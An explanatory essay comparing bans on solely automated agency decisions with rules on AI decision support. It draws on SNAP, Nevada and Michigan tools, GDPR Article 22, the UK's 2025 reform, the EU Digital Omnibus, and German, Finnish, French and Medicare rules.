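# Banning AI Final Decisions or Regulating AI Inside Agency Workflows

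## How agencies decide, and where AI enters

Public agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as who receives food aid, who may run a restaurant, how much tax a business owes and whether a traveller gets a visa. They have used computers for parts of this work for decades, and now use artificial intelligence to sort applications, predict which ones contain mistakes, propose outcomes and draft the letters that explain them. Lawmakers have responded with two strategies. One is to forbid the use of software to make the *final decision*, the act that settles a person's case and takes legal effect, such as a grant, a denial or a penalty. The other is to regulate *decision support*, meaning software output that informs a decision a human formally makes.

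A ban on AI final decisions and a rule about AI's influence on decisions can treat the same system very differently. Suppose a program reads a file and recommends refusal, and an official clicks to approve the recommendation. A ban on *solely automated decisions*, in which no human has any meaningful involvement, may not cover this arrangement because a person approved the result, but a rule about influence would. How much that difference matters depends on how much was still undecided when the official clicked, which requires following a case through an agency to see.

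### Rules, predictions and language models

"AI" covers several kinds of software. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, argue that the differences affect what an official can check and what a citizen can contest. Their simplest category is the hand-coded system, in which programmers write rules such as "if income exceeds the limit, reject." Benefit platforms such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS work this way. An expert can trace each result to a rule, although thousands of intersecting rules may be too complex for anyone to follow. A mistake in coding the policy affects every case the rule applies to. Fixed rules can also discriminate. A cut-off for people out of work for more than six months looks neutral but may disadvantage women on maternity leave.

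A statistical model learns from past cases which features went with which outcomes. It then produces a *risk score*, a prediction about a new person or case expressed as a number or category. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that weights facts about a case and converts the total into a probability, so an auditor can read the weights. Nobody can read a deep neural network this way, and explanations of its individual results are approximations.

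Language models learn from large bodies of general text, and agencies steer them with instructions in plain language. Their output is prose, which makes them easy to adopt and hard to test. New York City's MyCity chatbot, an example from Rystrøm and colleagues, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model's explanation of its answer may not match the process that produced the answer. An *AI agent* carries out a series of steps, including actions, without approval for each one.

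An agency's legal duties can depend on the kind of software it uses. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) is a US Department of Agriculture memo to the states that run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the country's main food-aid scheme. States need only notify the department of the bots and virtual agents on its list, most of which do routine clerical work, but they need approval before using machine learning or any logic that flags case records for review beyond the standard process.

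### One application, from form to appeal

SNAP is a useful example because federal rules fix most of the steps. At intake, a household can file an application with only a name, an address and a signature, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Office operations and application processing*. In New Mexico, a bot registers the application if the eligibility system already has a record of the applicant; otherwise, an employee completes the registration. Kentucky uses software to scan the household's documents, and a worker then assigns them to a case.

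The next step is *triage*, the sorting of cases by urgency, complexity or suspicion before anyone decides them. The ordinary deadline for benefits is 30 days after filing, and USDA's *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* gives 7 days for expedited service, which is for households in immediate need. Software could sort cases using the answers on the form, though a worker must still interview the household in time. If a family without food is sorted wrongly, it is not refused benefits but waits some weeks longer, and it may not realise that it was in the wrong queue.

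Gathering evidence requires an interview and the verification of certain facts. USDA allows only state merit-system employees to conduct the interview. *What Does Artificial Intelligence Mean for SNAP*, a guide from the anti-hunger group FRAC, describes these employees as nonpartisan public servants with extensive training. States can give some data entry to outside staff without federal approval, but in that work USDA does not let those staff fill in any field that could affect eligibility or the level of benefits. The rule therefore limits influence on decisions, even by clerks who don't make them. Georgia's renewal bot has a wider role. It fills in the information, finds mismatches with existing records and flags them for a worker, who then reviews the case.

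Scoring can come just before payment. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that in March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told state senators about an "AI case reading tool" that would scan every case before money went out and pick those most likely to contain a payment error. He said the tool had already completed 17,500 reads, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, according to a records request by the ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group. Route Fifty also cites the Brookings Institution's point that the federal error rate does not count wrongful rejections of applicants. A state can therefore improve its rate by catching wrong payments, but not by finding households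 it wrongly turned away.

The score selects whose file gets a second look, and those households may face more questions and a longer wait, but the score itself does not deny benefits. A tool of this kind can therefore be compatible with the position reported in *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2025), from APHSA, the association of state human-services agencies. Agency staff said in focus groups that SNAP policy did not then allow AI for decision-making.

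Nevada's unemployment office is a better example of AI used for recommendation and drafting. When a worker appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a referee holds a hearing by video. A Google system then compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, and produces a recommended decision for the referee to check, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The Nevada Independent reported that in tests on old appeals the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed documents in the file, although the agency's director said his staff had fixed both faults. Poor accuracy delayed the launch. The state was rolling the tool out in March 2026, at a total cost of $2.6 million, according to an Associated Press story in the Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

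Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that Nevada officials expect the time a referee needs to write a determination to fall from several hours to five minutes in some cases. The referee could still spend as long as before on the evidence, but many people discover flaws in their reasons by writing them out. A referee who receives a complete draft has to look for its faults instead. The referee may *override* the system, making a decision that departs from its output, or *rubber-stamp* the output, approving it without examining the case. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow a system's output when other information should have prevented it, and experiments have tested how far officials show it.

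A person must make the final decision on a SNAP application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Program administration and personnel requirements*, only merit-system employees of the state may certify a household, with exceptions for some recipients of disability and old-age benefits, for rural Alaska and for disasters. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a human a "gate" if the process can produce no decision without that person's contribution, and a "switch" if the process runs by default and the person can step in to stop or change it. A compulsory sign-off is a gate even if it becomes routine, so a gate alone does not ensure *meaningful human involvement*, a human part in the decision that is informed and able to change the result.

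Even in SNAP, software completes some steps without a worker's review. Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico let software process a household's periodic report when nothing has changed, so a worker sees only reports that are incomplete or show changes. Texas goes further, with a bot that compares the eligibility system with death records. When it finds a perfect match for a person who lives alone, it updates the case and triggers a notice that benefits will end. USDA lists this bot among those that need only notification. The bot follows a fixed rule and uses no prediction or language model, yet it sets in motion an *adverse decision*, one that denies, reduces or ends something or imposes a burden.

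The requirement that merit-system civil servants certify applicants may loosen. USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to propose trials in which people outside the merit system certify them instead. The invitation concerns human staff, not AI.

Before a state cuts benefits during an approved period, it must normally send a notice at least 10 days ahead. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) requires the state to explain in that notice, in easily understandable language, the proposed action, the reason for it and the right to a hearing. Software can easily fill in such a letter. For the Texas bot, the reason is the rule it applied. A language model can easily write a fluent paragraph of reasons, but they might have little to do with how it reached its recommendation.

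A household that objects has 90 days to ask for a hearing. For a state-level hearing, the agency has 60 days to hold it and decide. The hearing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) require an impartial official who was not directly involved in the original determination and was not the immediate supervisor of the worker who acted. The household may examine the case file and question the evidence, and the written decision must state the facts, the reasons and the regulations behind it. These rules protect strongly against bad decisions but less against poor selection of cases for review, because a score that only sent a file for extra checks need not be part of the evidence. Nevada has also put AI into the appeal stage, which is meant to catch earlier mistakes.

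### Why an agency is not a firm

A shop or an insurer can choose its own criteria for whom to serve, within the law, but an agency's powers come from statute. SNAP offices must base eligibility solely on the criteria in the governing Act and its regulations. A state therefore could not refuse a household because a model rated it as similar to households that had cheated, but it could use that rating to choose whom to investigate. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from this difference between what may justify a decision and what may guide the work around it.

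Agencies must also give reasons and follow a fair procedure. Some firms, such as lenders, have similar duties, but for the state they apply generally when it uses power over people. Software can make these duties harder to meet, as it did in Arkansas. The state used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued successfully, told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026) that for more than a year and a half Arkansas had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically". This is the winning side's account of the lawsuit. The people who lost hours could not switch to another Medicaid programme, and this lack of an alternative is perhaps the plainest reason to hold agencies to stricter rules than firms.

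### The two strategies

The case for a ban rests on individual judgment. An official can hear about circumstances that the form doesn't cover and can use *discretion*, the legal freedom to choose between outcomes based on the facts of a case. A ban is also a rule that people can understand and check. An applicant, a court or a journalist can ask who decided and expect a name. But a ban can slow down decisions that nobody would contest, such as the renewals that Illinois processes when a household reports no change. And if an official's signature is enough to comply, software can still decide nearly everything.

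Supporters of regulating AI's influence start from that last problem. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the human often enters the process only after others have chosen the system's objectives and data. He would regulate those earlier choices by limiting what a system may optimise and which data it may use, and would set thresholds that bring in a human reviewer. His argument best fits systems that adapt continuously, and his main example is an invented city. But the much simpler Michigan and Nevada tools also act before a decision is signed.

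Rules of this type usually require testing, records or an *impact assessment*, a written study of a system's likely effects, made before or during its use. Under USDA's approval process, for example, a state must explain how its tool will affect access to the programme and the duties of merit staff, and how it will audit the tool's individual actions if someone appeals.

Regulating AI inside agency workflows is difficult because of the *trigger*, the wording in a rule that determines which AI uses it covers. Almost everything on an official's screen has some influence on decisions, even the order of a list. If the trigger is broad, the agency has to assess even its spreadsheets, and if it is narrow, the agency can avoid the rule by describing a powerful tool as merely advisory. Such a rule is also harder to enforce than a ban on AI final decisions, because an inspector can see who signed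 a decision far more easily than what persuaded that person to sign it.

A legislature can combine the two strategies, as SNAP does. A human must certify, and the department must approve certain tools that shape the case beforehand. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a step before either strategy, which is to decide whether an agency should use AI for the task at all.

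The ban has the longer history. France passed its data protection law in January 1978, after a public row over a plan to link government files through a single identity number. Article 2 barred courts from basing any judgment about human behaviour, even in part, on automated processing that profiled a person's character. Administrative and private decisions could use such processing, but not as their sole basis. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results that an authority or firm used against them. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted the milder rule in Article 15, which gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or other significant effects based solely on automated evaluation of such things as their work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. It made exceptions for certain contracts and for laws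 that contained safeguards. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the word "solely". Neither EU law adopted the stricter French rule for courts.

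## Bans on decisions made by software alone

Under Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article therefore applies only if there is a decision, software made it alone, and its effects are serious enough.

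### What Article 22 covers

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles and help courts interpret them, says only that a decision may include a measure. The decision must concern an individual, because the GDPR protects the personal data of living people. A sole trader who fails to get a restaurant licence can therefore rely on Article 22, but a limited company cannot. A general policy, such as a higher fee for every licence, is not a decision about a particular person. Earlier steps in a case are harder to classify. A tool like Michigan's only selects files for review, which may not count as a decision, but the Court of Justice of the EU has treated one kind of score as a decision.

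"Automated processing" includes software that follows fixed rules as well as AI, so Article 22 could cover a European version of the Texas bot that ends food aid after a match with death records. Because the GDPR does not protect the dead, the article would apply only when the match was wrong and a living person lost aid.

Most of the difficulty with Article 22 comes from the word "solely". The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities, said in *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The ban still covers a system if an official applies every automatic result without influencing it. Nevada's referees would probably be enough to take that state's system outside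 Article 22 if they check its drafts, but a court would need a way to find out whether they do.

Agencies can rarely dispute that their decisions have legal effects. The working party's examples include entitlement to a social benefit, refusal of entry to a country and denial of citizenship. A tax assessment or a penalty would also qualify. Article 22 covers legal effects whether they help or harm the person, so an automatic grant of child benefit needs a legal ground just as an automatic refusal does.

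Other effects count if they are "similarly significant". Under the working party's guidelines, the relevant factors are whether a decision significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is lasting, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. A family without food that waits some weeks in the wrong queue could reasonably argue that the effect meets this standard, but someone whose parking permit arrives a day late could not.

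### Which exceptions an agency can use

Article 22(2) makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent or authorised by law. The contract exception covers decisions needed to enter into or perform a contract between the person and the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. It was made for lenders and insurers. A public body might use it to lease a municipal flat or hire staff, but benefits claimants and travellers have no contract with the benefits office or the border service.

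An agency could ask for explicit consent through a box on its form, but consent must be free, and recital 43 describes this as unlikely where there is a clear imbalance of power, in particular where the controller is a public authority. Someone who needs the agency's money to pay rent cannot easily refuse. Consent might work if people could choose to have a person decide their case just as fast and without penalty, but an agency that could offer this to everyone would have less reason to automate.

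This leaves authorisation by EU or national law as the exception that agencies can realistically use. The law must apply to the agency and include suitable measures to protect the person's rights. Under recital 41, it need not be an act of parliament unless the country's constitution requires one, but it must be clear, and people must be able to foresee how it will apply. Some legislatures have used this exception for single programmes, and others for whole classes of decisions.

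Article 22(3) gives people at least the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision, but only under the contract and consent exceptions. When an agency relies on a law instead, the safeguards are whatever that law provides, as long as they are suitable. Recital 71 lists human intervention as a safeguard in every case, but recitals are not binding in the way articles are. People dealing with an agency, who have the least choice about dealing with the controller, therefore depend more than others on how well the national legislature drafted its statute.

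Article 22(4) also limits the use of sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. This makes disability benefit decisions difficult to automate, since they usually depend on the claimant's health.

### Police and prosecutors

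The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, applies when police forces, prosecutors and prisons process data to deal with crime. The EU adopted both laws on the same day in April 2016. A tax office can fall under both laws. The GDPR applies when it assesses what a trader owes, and the directive applies when it uses criminal powers to investigate the same trader for fraud.

Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision. It makes no exception for consent or contract, which makes sense for someone under arrest. The authorising law must provide at least a right to human intervention, which makes the directive stricter on this point than the GDPR's rules for a benefits office. The directive is looser in that a legal effect counts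 only if it is adverse, so software that closes a case in the suspect's favour would normally need no special authority.

Article 11(3) prohibits profiling, the automated evaluation of people's traits or behaviour, if it results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. This prohibition does not contain the word "solely", so a police force that used such a profile would break it even if an officer signed every resulting decision. The directive's article on bans therefore also includes a small rule on how software may influence human decisions.

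### A right or a prohibition

Article 22(1) uses the word "right", and lawyers argued for years about whether a person has to invoke it. Suppose an agency uses software alone to refuse 50,000 applications, none of the three exceptions applies, and 200 people object. If Article 22 is a right that people must invoke, the agency must give those 200 people a human decision, and the other 49,800 refusals stand. If it is a prohibition, all 50,000 refusals were unlawful from the start, and a data protection authority can act without waiting for a complaint. Many of the people affected would not know that software had refused them, so a right that depends on objection would mostly help those with help from a lawyer or an advice centre.

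The text favours the narrower reading. Article 22 is in the chapter on the rights of the data subject (the person whose data is processed), next to the right to object, and it doesn't use the word "prohibited", which the same legislature used in Article 11 of the directive. Luca Tosoni argued in *The Right to Object to Automated Individual Decisions* (2021) that Article 22(1) should be treated as a right that applies only if people exercise it.

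The working party preferred to read Article 22(1) as a prohibition, and the structure of the article supports that reading. If software could decide freely until someone objected, an exception for people who had explicitly consented would be almost unnecessary. A right to human intervention in the excepted cases would also be odd if everybody else could get the same thing by objecting. The Court of Justice agreed in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, describing Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This settles the question for agencies in the EU unless the legislature changes the text.

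### The UK's change of default

The UK kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. These definitions largely match how regulators already read the old law. Article 22B, however, drops the old law's general prohibition, so a controller may take a significant decision by software alone on almost any lawful basis for processing data. Before February 2026, a council that wanted software to decide applications for parking permits would normally have needed a law that required or authorised this. Now it can rely on its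 ordinary public task, provided that it follows the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

Article 22B still prohibits software alone from taking two kinds of significant decision. The first is a decision that relies even partly on sensitive data, unless the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind it, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The second is a decision that relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as crime prevention and emergencies. This second prohibition hardly affects agencies, because they cannot use that basis for their public tasks anyway. The rule on sensitive data affects them a great deal, since it keeps decisions on health-related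 benefits under nearly the same restrictions as the old law, while much of licensing, local tax and housing administration is now open to full automation.

The Act made a similar change for the police. Previously, they could make a significant decision by software alone only if a law required or authorised it. Now they need special grounds only when the decision uses sensitive data. For other decisions the safeguards apply instead, but the police can set them aside for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation, if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

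None of this gives an agency new powers. If a statute assigns a decision to a particular officer, data protection law does not authorise software to make it. But the UK has moved close to the reading of Article 22 that the Court of Justice rejected, under which software may make decisions and anyone who objects has to say so.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, suggested a smaller change as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. According to the cover note of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Commission explicitly denied any intention to weaken protections. The Commission's proposal would have replaced the first two paragraphs of Article 22, removing the "right not to be subject". Instead, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects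 could rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the same three grounds applied. The contract ground would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

The case for the change was legal certainty, which is a fair argument for the contract exception. A bank could almost always hire more clerks, so the exception would cover almost nothing if an automated decision were "necessary" only when no human could make it. The recital in the first compromise draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where national governments negotiate, states that the possibility of a human decision does not prevent the controller from using software. It adds that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one, but this comparison does not include a human decision.

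*Beyond Simplification*, by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, criticizes both parts of the proposal. EDRi argues that the new wording turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also argues that the looser necessity test could make automation the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention might then become a formality. EDRi says such a substantive policy change should go through a full legislative proposal with a fundamental rights assessment, not a simplification package.

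EDRi's objection to the contract test is stronger than its objection to the sentence structure. "May only where" and "may not unless" are logically equivalent, and the list of grounds would have stayed closed. The new sentence might also have settled whether people must invoke Article 22. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they might read the conditions of a permission more generously. Public agencies had little at stake either way, because the Commission left the wording of their main ground, authorisation by law, unchanged.

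The Council soon dropped the rewording of Article 22. Its first compromise draft dates from 20 February 2026, and by March EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the change to the article's structure appeared to be gone. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* stated more firmly that the proposal to weaken the article was no longer present. This was slightly overstated, because part of the Commission's idea survived in the recital. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on the second compromise text, explains that several governments had asked for changes and that the new text preserves "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But the recital still clarifies that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be taken without relying on software alone. A bank that wants to automate loan refusals would get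 most of what the Commission offered, but with less legal weight because it is in a recital.

The presidency, the government that chairs the Council's meetings, then produced five compromise texts between January and June. The Council of the EU's cover note of 22 June lists the last adjustments before the draft went to the ambassadors. They cover subjects such as pseudonymised data, biometrics and tax cooperation, and none concerns automated decisions.

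The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A summary by SCL, a British association for technology law, covers the definition of personal data, sensitive data in AI systems, research and breach notification, but not Article 22. That omission would be consistent with a change confined to a recital, but it does not establish that the April wording survived. Anyone relying on the Council's position should check the mandate itself, document ST 14756/26, which White links to in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

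The only sign of Parliament's direction is a draft report. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes the joint text, which the civil liberties and industry committees published in late June. It largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. A draft report is not Parliament's position, and SCL described negotiations as dependent on Parliament's mandate. Negotiations still appeared to be waiting for that mandate in Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's news round-up dated 24 November. The existing Article 22 stays in force until both institutions agree on a text.

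The Law Enforcement Directive could be amended next. The recitals in the Council of the EU's February draft call for adapting it to the amended GDPR after the omnibus becomes law, but they do not specify any change to Article 11.

### Adding one human

An official's signature may be enough to take a system outside any of these versions of the ban. Suppose software refuses 2,400 applications a day, and the agency appoints four officials to approve the refusals. Each official gets 600 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves 48 seconds per file with no breaks. The officials are trained, have the legal power to change any result, and occasionally do so. The agency will argue that the decisions are no longer solely automated.

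A court might disagree, given the working party's view of fabricated involvement, and the GDPR requires the agency to be able to demonstrate its compliance. But someone must first bring a case, and an applicant who receives a letter with an official's name on it has no obvious reason to suspect that the official spent less than a minute on the file.

If the agency's argument succeeds, the applicant loses both the protection of the ban and the safeguards that a law authorising the automation would have contained, because the agency no longer needs such a law. The GDPR's specific duty to explain the logic of an automated decision also depends on Article 22. The applicant may therefore have fewer rights when a person spends 48 seconds on the case than when software decides it alone. Other duties still apply. Article 35 of the GDPR, for example, requires an impact assessment for certain extensive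 automated evaluations of people on which decisions with legal effects are based, and it does not say that the decisions must be based "solely" on automation.

The UK's reform weakens this incentive without removing it. A British agency can often lawfully automate the whole decision, so it does not need a token human to avoid a prohibition. But the agency is still exempt from the safeguards in Article 22C if a human's involvement counts as meaningful.

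Defenders of the ban can reply that it makes an agency assign responsibility, even when it does not improve the decision. To comply, the agency can either ask for a law permitting full automation or give an official the authority to change the result. If it asks for a law, politicians have to defend the automation in public and write down its safeguards. If it gives an official authority, an appeal body can question that person, who can also refuse to sign and warn a manager that the system is producing nonsense. Without the ban, an agency could introduce full automation through a procurement contract, and the vendor, the IT department and the policy team might pass a complaint about a bad refusal back and forth.

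This reply is convincing about the first route but less so about the second, because the agency itself is legally responsible for its decisions whether or not a human signs them. The ban adds a person to each case, but that person may have little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how the blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on the nearest human, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An official with 48 seconds per file is in that position. In Arkansas, a signature under each home-care cut would not have made the algorithm easier to explain.

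The ban is probably most useful where the legislature carefully considers which automated decisions to authorise and agencies cannot easily obtain human signatures. Agencies that decide cases in bulk can usually obtain them easily, and they also have the most to gain from automation.

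## Which decisions software may make

A legislature that authorises automated decisions has to say which ones. Some laws sort decisions by how much judgment they need, and others by the kind of software or by whether the outcome favours the person affected. In Australia the main requirement is that parliament has given permission.

Even a late-filing penalty, which looks mechanical, can require human judgment. Suppose a tax office charges £100 for any return that arrives after 31 January. A café owner broke her hip on 25 January, left hospital on 3 February and filed on 20 February. Under the UK's Finance Act 2009, she owes nothing if she had a "reasonable excuse" and, once it ended, filed "without unreasonable delay". Software can compare the filing date with the deadline, but someone has to judge whether 17 days is unreasonable for a person on crutches with a business to run. The filing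 date can also be hard to determine, for example if she uploaded the return on 30 January and the website rejected it over a missing field.

### Discretion

Germany has had a general rule on fully automated decisions since 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling's study of automated administrative acts. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an agency issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An agency typically has discretion over whether to close a restaurant that broke a hygiene rule. It has a margin of assessment when courts largely accept its view of whether the facts meet a vague standard, as they do with the marking of state exams. The permitting provision can be a single sentence, as in Gesetze Bayern's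 *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, which lets public broadcasters automate their licence-fee notices and repeats the two exclusions. Such a provision can also serve as the authorising law that Article 22(2) of the GDPR requires.

Section 35a keeps fewer judgments from software than it appears to. German courts usually decide for themselves what a vague term means and whether an agency applied it correctly, so most vague terms, normally including "reasonable excuse", give the agency no margin of assessment. If a statute said that the office must charge £100 unless the taxpayer had a reasonable excuse, the official would have neither a choice of outcome nor a margin of assessment. Software could then decide the whole case if another provision permitted it, although somebody would still need to weigh the café owner's 17 days.

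Tax and social benefits have their own rules, in section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code and section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. As Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, these rules allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and they let the agency choose whether to automate. Taxpayers can supply such a reason in a free-text field on the return. These rules suit the café owner better than section 35a, because her explanation would take her file out of the automatic queue. They help her only if she knows that a broken hip might count and mentions it before the penalty goes out.

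A legislature can also remove the judgment from the statute. German tax officials must waive the surcharge for a late return if the taxpayer credibly shows that the delay was excusable. But when an annual return arrives more than 14 months after the end of the tax year, the surcharge generally becomes compulsory and the excuse no longer counts. That makes the decision much easier to automate. A discretion test therefore protects individual judgment only where the statute still allows it, and an agency that wants to automate has a reason to ask for stricter rules.

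Finlex's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), the Swedish text of the Finnish act, added a chapter on automated decisions to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act from 1 May 2023. The chapter covers decisions that close a matter without a person reviewing and approving them. An authority may automate such a decision if nothing in the case needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. An official could therefore read the café owner's hospital letter and record that her excuse is valid, and software could then cancel the penalty and write to her.

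The software must follow processing rules that the authority has drafted in advance from the applicable law. This makes the system easier to check, but it can also hide a judgment. Suppose the drafter decides that a delay is unreasonable if it lasts more than 14 days after discharge from hospital, and the café owner misses this limit by three days. The rule looks as mechanical as the deadline, but it applies a judgment that the drafter made months earlier, without knowing about her.

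The best defence of such rules is that agencies have always used internal guidelines to settle typical cases in advance, and that software goes wrong only when a case has unusual facts. But the software has to recognise those facts, and a form often has no box for them. Finland partly deals with this by giving people a free review that a person must decide. The authority doesn't have to offer this review when it grants a party's claim and the claim affects nobody else.

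Finnish agencies sometimes automate less than the act allows. The chapter does not exclude sanctions, but Finnish Customs does not automate them, so a person would decide a penalty there. The chapter does not cover the system at PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, when the system drafts a decision for an officer to handle. A tax office could also have software draft penalty decisions for an officer.

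### Software that revises its own rules

Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, does not use learning AI for its automated decisions. France has a constitutional limit on such systems. In June 2018, its Constitutional Council upheld a data protection provision that gave agencies more freedom to decide individual cases by algorithm alone, because the law included safeguards (*Décision n° 2018-765 DC*, 2018). For example, an agency must tell people that it used an algorithm, and it must not rely on the algorithm alone when they appeal.

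The law also required the agency to keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it could explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it had applied the algorithm to them. The Council concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. If a system revises its rules overnight, two people with identical facts can receive different decisions on consecutive days, even though no one with legal authority changed the rules.

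It is less clear how much AI this excludes. An amendment to the same bill in the Assemblée nationale cited deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as an example of algorithms that an agency no longer controls and cannot explain. But an agency can test a trained network and then freeze it so that it no longer changes. The agency must still be able to explain each result in detail, which is probably the greater obstacle.

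The French rule could still allow a wrong decision in the café owner's case. The tax office could not rely solely on a system that retrained itself every night on officials' latest rulings about excuses, unless staff validated each update. A frozen model that scored excuse letters would pass the self-revision test, but the office would struggle to explain why "broken hip" scored lower than "flooded office". The crude 14-day rule would easily pass both tests because it never changes and anyone can explain it, but it would still produce the wrong decision if 17 days was reasonable. The limit also applies only to decisions based solely on an algorithm, so the office could use even the self-revising system if an official was genuinely involved.

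### Software approves, a person refuses

A third design lets software approve cases but requires a person to refuse them. Most people who get what they asked for don't need a hearing, so the agency can spend its staff time on those who might be refused. The agency also avoids delaying easy approvals.

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, is testing a version of this called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The test began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run until the end of 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. It covers selected services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Traditional Medicare had previously used prior authorisation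 (approval before treatment) only in limited schemes. CMS argues in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the notice that set up the model, that those schemes considerably reduced spending on the services they covered.

Private companies run the reviews in Medicare's six-state test. A doctor can ask for authorisation in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the companies use AI to issue initial decisions, but a licensed clinician must sign off before they formally deny a request. The sign-off requirement applies to denials, which leaves room for software to approve requests alone.

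The clinician's independence matters because the company may receive a payment for each pre-payment review that ends in a denied claim, under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, although CMS adjusts payments for quality. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them, and has sued for records about the systems. The most useful figure would be how often clinicians reject denials the AI proposes.

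The effect of a rule about denials also depends on which results count as denials. The version history of CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) records that a February update clarified two further results, dismissal and "provisional partial affirmation". A patient whose request the company dismisses still has no authorisation, but a rule covering only formal denials may not protect them. Such a rule also doesn't prevent delay. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* summarises an April 2026 news report on hospital data given to Congress, which showed patients waiting longer for care. Hospitals have a financial interest in opposing the model, but one would expect an added review to lengthen waits. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an appeal is possible only after the provider has performed the service and submitted a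 claim. If a doctor won't take that financial risk, the patient goes without treatment and there is no claim to appeal.

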